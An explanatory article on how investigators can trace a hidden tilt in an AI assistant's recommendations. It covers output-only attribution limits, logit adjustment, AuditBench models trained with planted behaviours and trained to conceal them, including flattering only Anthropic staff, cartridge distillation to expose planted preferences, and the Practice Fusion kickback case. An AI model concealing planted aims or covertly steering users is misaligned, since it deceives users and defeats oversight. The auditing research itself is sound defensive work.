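The evidence for the first step is a count of recommendations and a sound baseline. For the second, buyers can rank the same bids with the suppliers' names removed, or the firm can check whether Supplier A's orders turn out worse even though the assistant recommends that supplier more often. The third step rules out causes outside the system, such as a manager who describes Supplier A's bids more warmly when he types them in. The best evidence here is a counterfactual replay in which removing one component makes the tilt disappear. The fourth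 step usually depends on contracts, internal messages or witnesses, and on a record of what the assistant disclosed.

If the investigator is 90% sure of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 66% chance of being right (0.9⁴). Even a sample large enough to make the first step certain would raise that to only 73%.

Some decisions can be made before every step is complete. After the second step, the firm has good reason to stop trusting the assistant in close calls, and after the third, the assistant's developer can repair it. The fourth step distinguishes manipulation from error.

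### Six causes of the same tilt

The table lists six possible causes and, for each, an observation that would help distinguish it from the others. The operator is the company that builds a product on top of a language model.

| Possible cause | What an investigator would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Supplier A is famous in the training text | Equally famous suppliers get the same advantage, including in other companies' models, and it disappears when invented names replace the real ones |
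| Supplier A has optimised its web pages for AI assistants | The tilt disappears when the assistant can't search the web, and shifts toward Supplier B if B copies the same tricks |
| The operator's instructions favour Supplier A | The tilt disappears without the instructions, even with web search on |
| The developer trained the model on users' approval | The favoured supplier changes with what the user seems to want, and the effect is weaker in the version saved before that training |
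| Someone planted a preference during training | The tilt survives without instructions or web search, doesn't extend to equally famous rivals, and is absent from the original model |
| The model has an aim of its own | The model finds new ways to pursue the aim when the old ones stop working, and the training records show no one putting it there |

Removing suspected causes one at a time can be misleading when two causes operate together. If the operator's instructions and a planted preference would each be enough to put Supplier A first, deleting the instructions changes nothing, and the investigator might wrongly clear the operator. Testing combinations of removals is safer. Three removable components give eight combinations, including the unchanged system and the one with all three removed.

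The hardest cause to establish is a goal of the model's own. A developer could plant a goal instead of a simple habit, and a model with a planted goal might also adapt when someone blocked its usual methods, so behaviour alone can't show where the goal came from. It is also hard to see why a model would develop a preference for a steel supplier. An assistant that discouraged the manager from trying rival software would be a more plausible case, but a sales instruction from its maker could have the same effect.

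The firm could run some of these tests itself by hiding the suppliers' names or turning off web search. It would need the operator's help to remove secret instructions, and the developer's help to compare versions of the model.

### Why outputs can't locate the cause

An investigator who can only ask questions and read answers faces a limit that a larger sample can't remove. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) calls this limit the Inference Attribution Problem and proves a simple version of it.

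A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then picking one. The software that runs the model can adjust those probabilities just before the choice, without changing the model or its instructions. To get any probabilities the operator wants, the software adds this amount to each token's score:

adjustment = ln(desired probability / model's own probability)

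Suppose the next token decides whether a shopping assistant recommends a sponsored product, and the model gives that a 20% chance. One company adjusts the model's probabilities before the token is chosen, multiplying the 20% by 1.1 and the remaining 80% by 0.975, so the customer gets a sponsored recommendation 22% of the time. Another company could retrain its model to produce 22% without any adjustment. If the two systems' final probabilities match on every question, a customer couldn't learn which system was which by asking questions, no matter how many they asked.

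The proof requires only that the model already gives some probability to every token the operator wants, which is almost always the case. Camargo extends the argument, less formally, to hidden instructions, retrieved documents and further training. Adjusting probabilities at scale is also practical, since some companies already do it to watermark text so that software can later recognise it as machine-written. But the paper offers no evidence that any major provider secretly uses the technique for commercial or political ends.

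The result applies only to an investigator who is limited to the outputs. One who can switch off the adjustment will see the first assistant return to 20% while the second stays at 22%. Comparing the commercial service with a trusted copy of the model can also help, but a difference could have several causes, such as another version of the model, hidden instructions or different settings.

Camargo also suggests asking an assistant to compare Brand A with Brand B, then Brand B with Brand A. If it prefers whichever brand comes first, the cause is word order. If it prefers Brand A both times, the investigator has ruled out that innocent explanation but still doesn't know which part of the system is responsible.

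The paper's most ambitious proposal is attestation, in which secure hardware would compute cryptographic fingerprints of the model, the rules for adjusting its output and the software that runs it, then sign them with the date. If a tilt began on 3 March and only the fingerprint of the adjustment rules changed that day, the investigator would know to examine those rules first. The fingerprint would prove which rules ran, but someone would still have to read them and judge whether they were fair. It also wouldn't reveal a change outside the company, such as a supplier rewriting the web pages the assistant consults.

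### Questioning a model that hides its behaviour

A planted preference, such as favouring Supplier A, is hard to find even for someone who has the model itself, because it is spread across billions of numbers rather than written in a line of code. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an investigator can discover such behaviour when the model doesn't disclose it.

Researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each adopt one of 14 behaviours. These included subtle self-promotion, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it.

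The models often revealed their planted behaviours when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used example answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised answers that did. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging disclosure gives 56 models.

An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model without knowing what was wrong with it. It finished each investigation with ten guesses, and a language-model judge counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

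| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many attempts to make the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool chose | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the model's internal calculations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

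In the three successful tools, a second language model generated many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. The honesty adjustment did harm because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

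The 58.0% also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text continuation succeeded more than 80% of the time with models trained on documents, perhaps because such a model can reproduce what it read about itself. With models trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that wanted a biased assistant would probably train it on examples of the sales pitch it wanted, so 22.2% may be the more realistic figure.

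Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When a tool made the models write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then discovered the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker concealment training. If an assistant tries to influence only a few customers, an investigator might be able to identify those customers in the same way.

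Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an agent would report one in a model that has none. Allowing the agent ten guesses also made the test lenient. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that emerge gradually, and their main results come from a single base model. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better.

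An agent also succeeded just by naming a behaviour, such as a model promoting itself, without having to identify the training method that caused it. Someone who has counted thousands of tilted recommendations already knows about the behaviour, and would use these tools mainly to learn when the tilt appears and whether the model's responses mention where the tilt came from.

### Making a hidden preference easier to see

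A firm that pays a contractor to customise an open-weight model can compare the result with the original. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to expose preferences that rarely appear in ordinary conversation.

Researchers planted a preference for owls in one copy of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and a preference for the soft drink Fanta in another. To plant the owl preference, they told a "teacher" copy always to name the owl as its favourite animal, then trained a "student" to match the teacher's token probabilities on unrelated subjects. The student acquired the preference although its training text never mentioned owls. They stopped training while the student still revealed its preference only when asked about that topic.

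Even when a suspect model's answers don't reveal its preference, the preference slightly changes the model's probabilities on every subject. To expose it, the investigator attaches a small set of adjustable numbers, called a cartridge, to the original model, which reads them before each prompt. The investigator trains only the cartridge, to make the original model imitate the suspect model's probabilities on 5,000 everyday prompts. The cartridge has about 4 million numbers, compared with 3 billion in the model, so it can't copy every difference between the two models. It captures the strongest consistent difference and loses many of the scattered changes that hid the preference. With the cartridge attached, the original model then mentions the preferred thing, such as owls or Fanta, where the suspect model would not have.

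In an analysis of the owl model, the eight strongest components of the difference contained 86% of the preference but only 51% of the overall change. That supports the explanation, at least for this kind of bias.

Finally, an auditing agent called Petri questioned the models in 30 sessions for each test. The table shows the share of sessions in which Petri identified the preference, and includes results for a second model, Qwen3-4B.

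| Model and preference | Suspect model | Original model with cartridge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, owls | 37% | 70% |
| Llama, Fanta | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3, owls | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen3, Fanta | 8% | 47% |

Detection was worse when Talaei and colleagues trained a whole copy of the Llama model, which has more capacity than a cartridge. Petri found the Fanta preference in 47% of sessions with the copy and the owl preference in 17%, because the copy had also learned when not to show them. Cartridges 16 tokens long amplified the preference more than shorter or longer ones. An investigator wouldn't know the best size beforehand, so Talaei and colleagues recommend trying five sizes and reporting the strongest result. As with any search through several tests, this makes a harmless quirk more likely to look suspicious.

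The comparison helps rule out some of the six causes. If the original model already favoured a famous brand, both models share that preference, so it largely cancels out. A preference that the cartridge brings out probably entered during customisation. The method can't show whether the contractor planted it or whether it arose by accident from training on users' approval.

It is also worse at detecting a slight bias than its results suggest. The planted preferences were strong when the model was asked about their subject, and hidden only when it was asked about others. In one of the later tests, the owl model named the owl in 94% of its answers about animals before any amplification. Talaei and colleagues accept that a very weak bias could escape detection, but argue that it would be unlikely to affect the model's behavior. That argument is less reassuring for an assistant with millions of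 users, because a rise in sponsored recommendations from 20% to 22% affects two customers in every hundred.

The researchers also gave Petri special guidelines for finding preferences. They planted each bias through an instruction to the teacher, which suits the cartridge because a cartridge works much like an instruction placed before the prompt. They expect weaker results for biases planted by other means, such as corrupted training data. The method also needs the suspect model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Like AuditBench, it has been shown to find biases that researchers planted, but its performance on a bias that arose by accident is still unknown.

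### Practice Fusion and the paid alerts

The Practice Fusion case, settled in January 2020, shows how investigators established all four steps for a real product. Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for keeping health records and earned some of its income from drug companies that sponsored alerts in it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, an opioid maker called "Pharma Co. X" in the document signed a $959,700 contract for an alert about pain and an accompanying study. Pharma Co. X was Purdue Pharma, whose chairman later admitted in court that Purdue had conspired with Practice Fusion, the Department of Justice reported.

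The software followed fixed rules and did not use a language model. One alert prompted the doctor to record a pain score. Another recommended a longer questionnaire if the patient had scored at least four out of ten twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. A third prompted the doctor for a treatment plan and displayed a menu that listed opioids, including extended-release ones, alongside physical therapy and ordinary painkillers.

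Extended-release opioids are highly addictive. In March 2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain, and to start with immediate-release drugs if they prescribed opioids. The alerts went against this advice. They ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times.

**A statistical monitor could have found the tilt toward extended-release opioids.** Within five months, Practice Fusion's own analysis showed a general shift from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. The company also admitted that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who didn't. In its criminal charges, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) went beyond the admitted facts and attributed tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to the alerts.

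That comparison alone could mislead, because the alerts appeared for patients in pain, and doctors with many such patients would see more alerts and prescribe more opioids anyway. A marketing document quoted in the charges mentions a test group and a control group of health-care providers. If Practice Fusion assigned doctors to them at random, comparing the groups would avoid most of this problem. Otherwise, a monitor could compare the same doctors before and after July 2016, and again after the alerts ended.

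The monitor would also have had to count mentions of extended-release opioids in general, because the menu never named the sponsor's products and a search for brand names would have found nothing. Purdue, the sponsor, had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it could profit from promoting the whole category.

Another measure, from a public poster about the project, could have been misleading. The share of care plans mentioning opioid therapy had reportedly fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%, but according to the charges, the poster left out what doctors prescribed. Doctors with the alerts also completed thousands more care plans a month than doctors without them, so the share mentioning opioid therapy could fall even if the number of plans mentioning it rose.

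**Medical records could have helped to rule out patients' needs as the cause.** An investigator could have checked prescribing against the official guidelines by counting extended-release opioid prescriptions for patients who had never taken an opioid. Outcomes would have been weaker evidence. Only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the lowest figure among the treatments that Practice Fusion compared, but doctors may have given these drugs to the patients who were hardest to treat.

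An expert could have found the mechanism by reading the software's rules, checking which patients triggered each alert, and noticing that the menu presented extended-release opioids as equal to safer treatments. Practice Fusion could have tested that option's effect by removing it for a random half of doctors. Neither step would have established the motive, because a designer who only wanted a complete list might have written the same menu.

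**Finding the hidden aim required documents and testimony.** Practice Fusion had estimated that the alert would bring the sponsor 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue. One employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the sponsor in person. The sponsor's marketing staff asked for the alert to include extended-release opioids. Another Practice Fusion employee reported that the sponsor repeatedly named "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main objective.

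The contract would have given the opposite impression, because it stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of the sponsor's products. An investigator who had the contract but not the emails would have found a payment and an apparently respectable reason for it.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The criminal part included a fine of about $25.4 million. The rest settled civil claims, some of which concerned thirteen other sponsored alerts and the software's certification. Those claims remain allegations, except for what the company admitted in the criminal case.

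The criminal case rested on a law against kickbacks, which forbids taking payment to recommend products that federal health programmes pay for. Prosecutors could therefore focus on the payment and its purpose, without having to prove that an alert had caused any particular prescription. The agreement also required an independent organisation to approve future sponsored alerts before doctors saw them.

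Practice Fusion also had to publish records of its conduct. *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont, links to more than 400 documents. Similar records would make a statistical investigation of an AI assistant much easier. If an investigator learned from an email who sponsored a paid change and when it took effect, they could compare the assistant's recommendations of the sponsor's product before and after that date, instead of searching thousands of products and dates for a bias.
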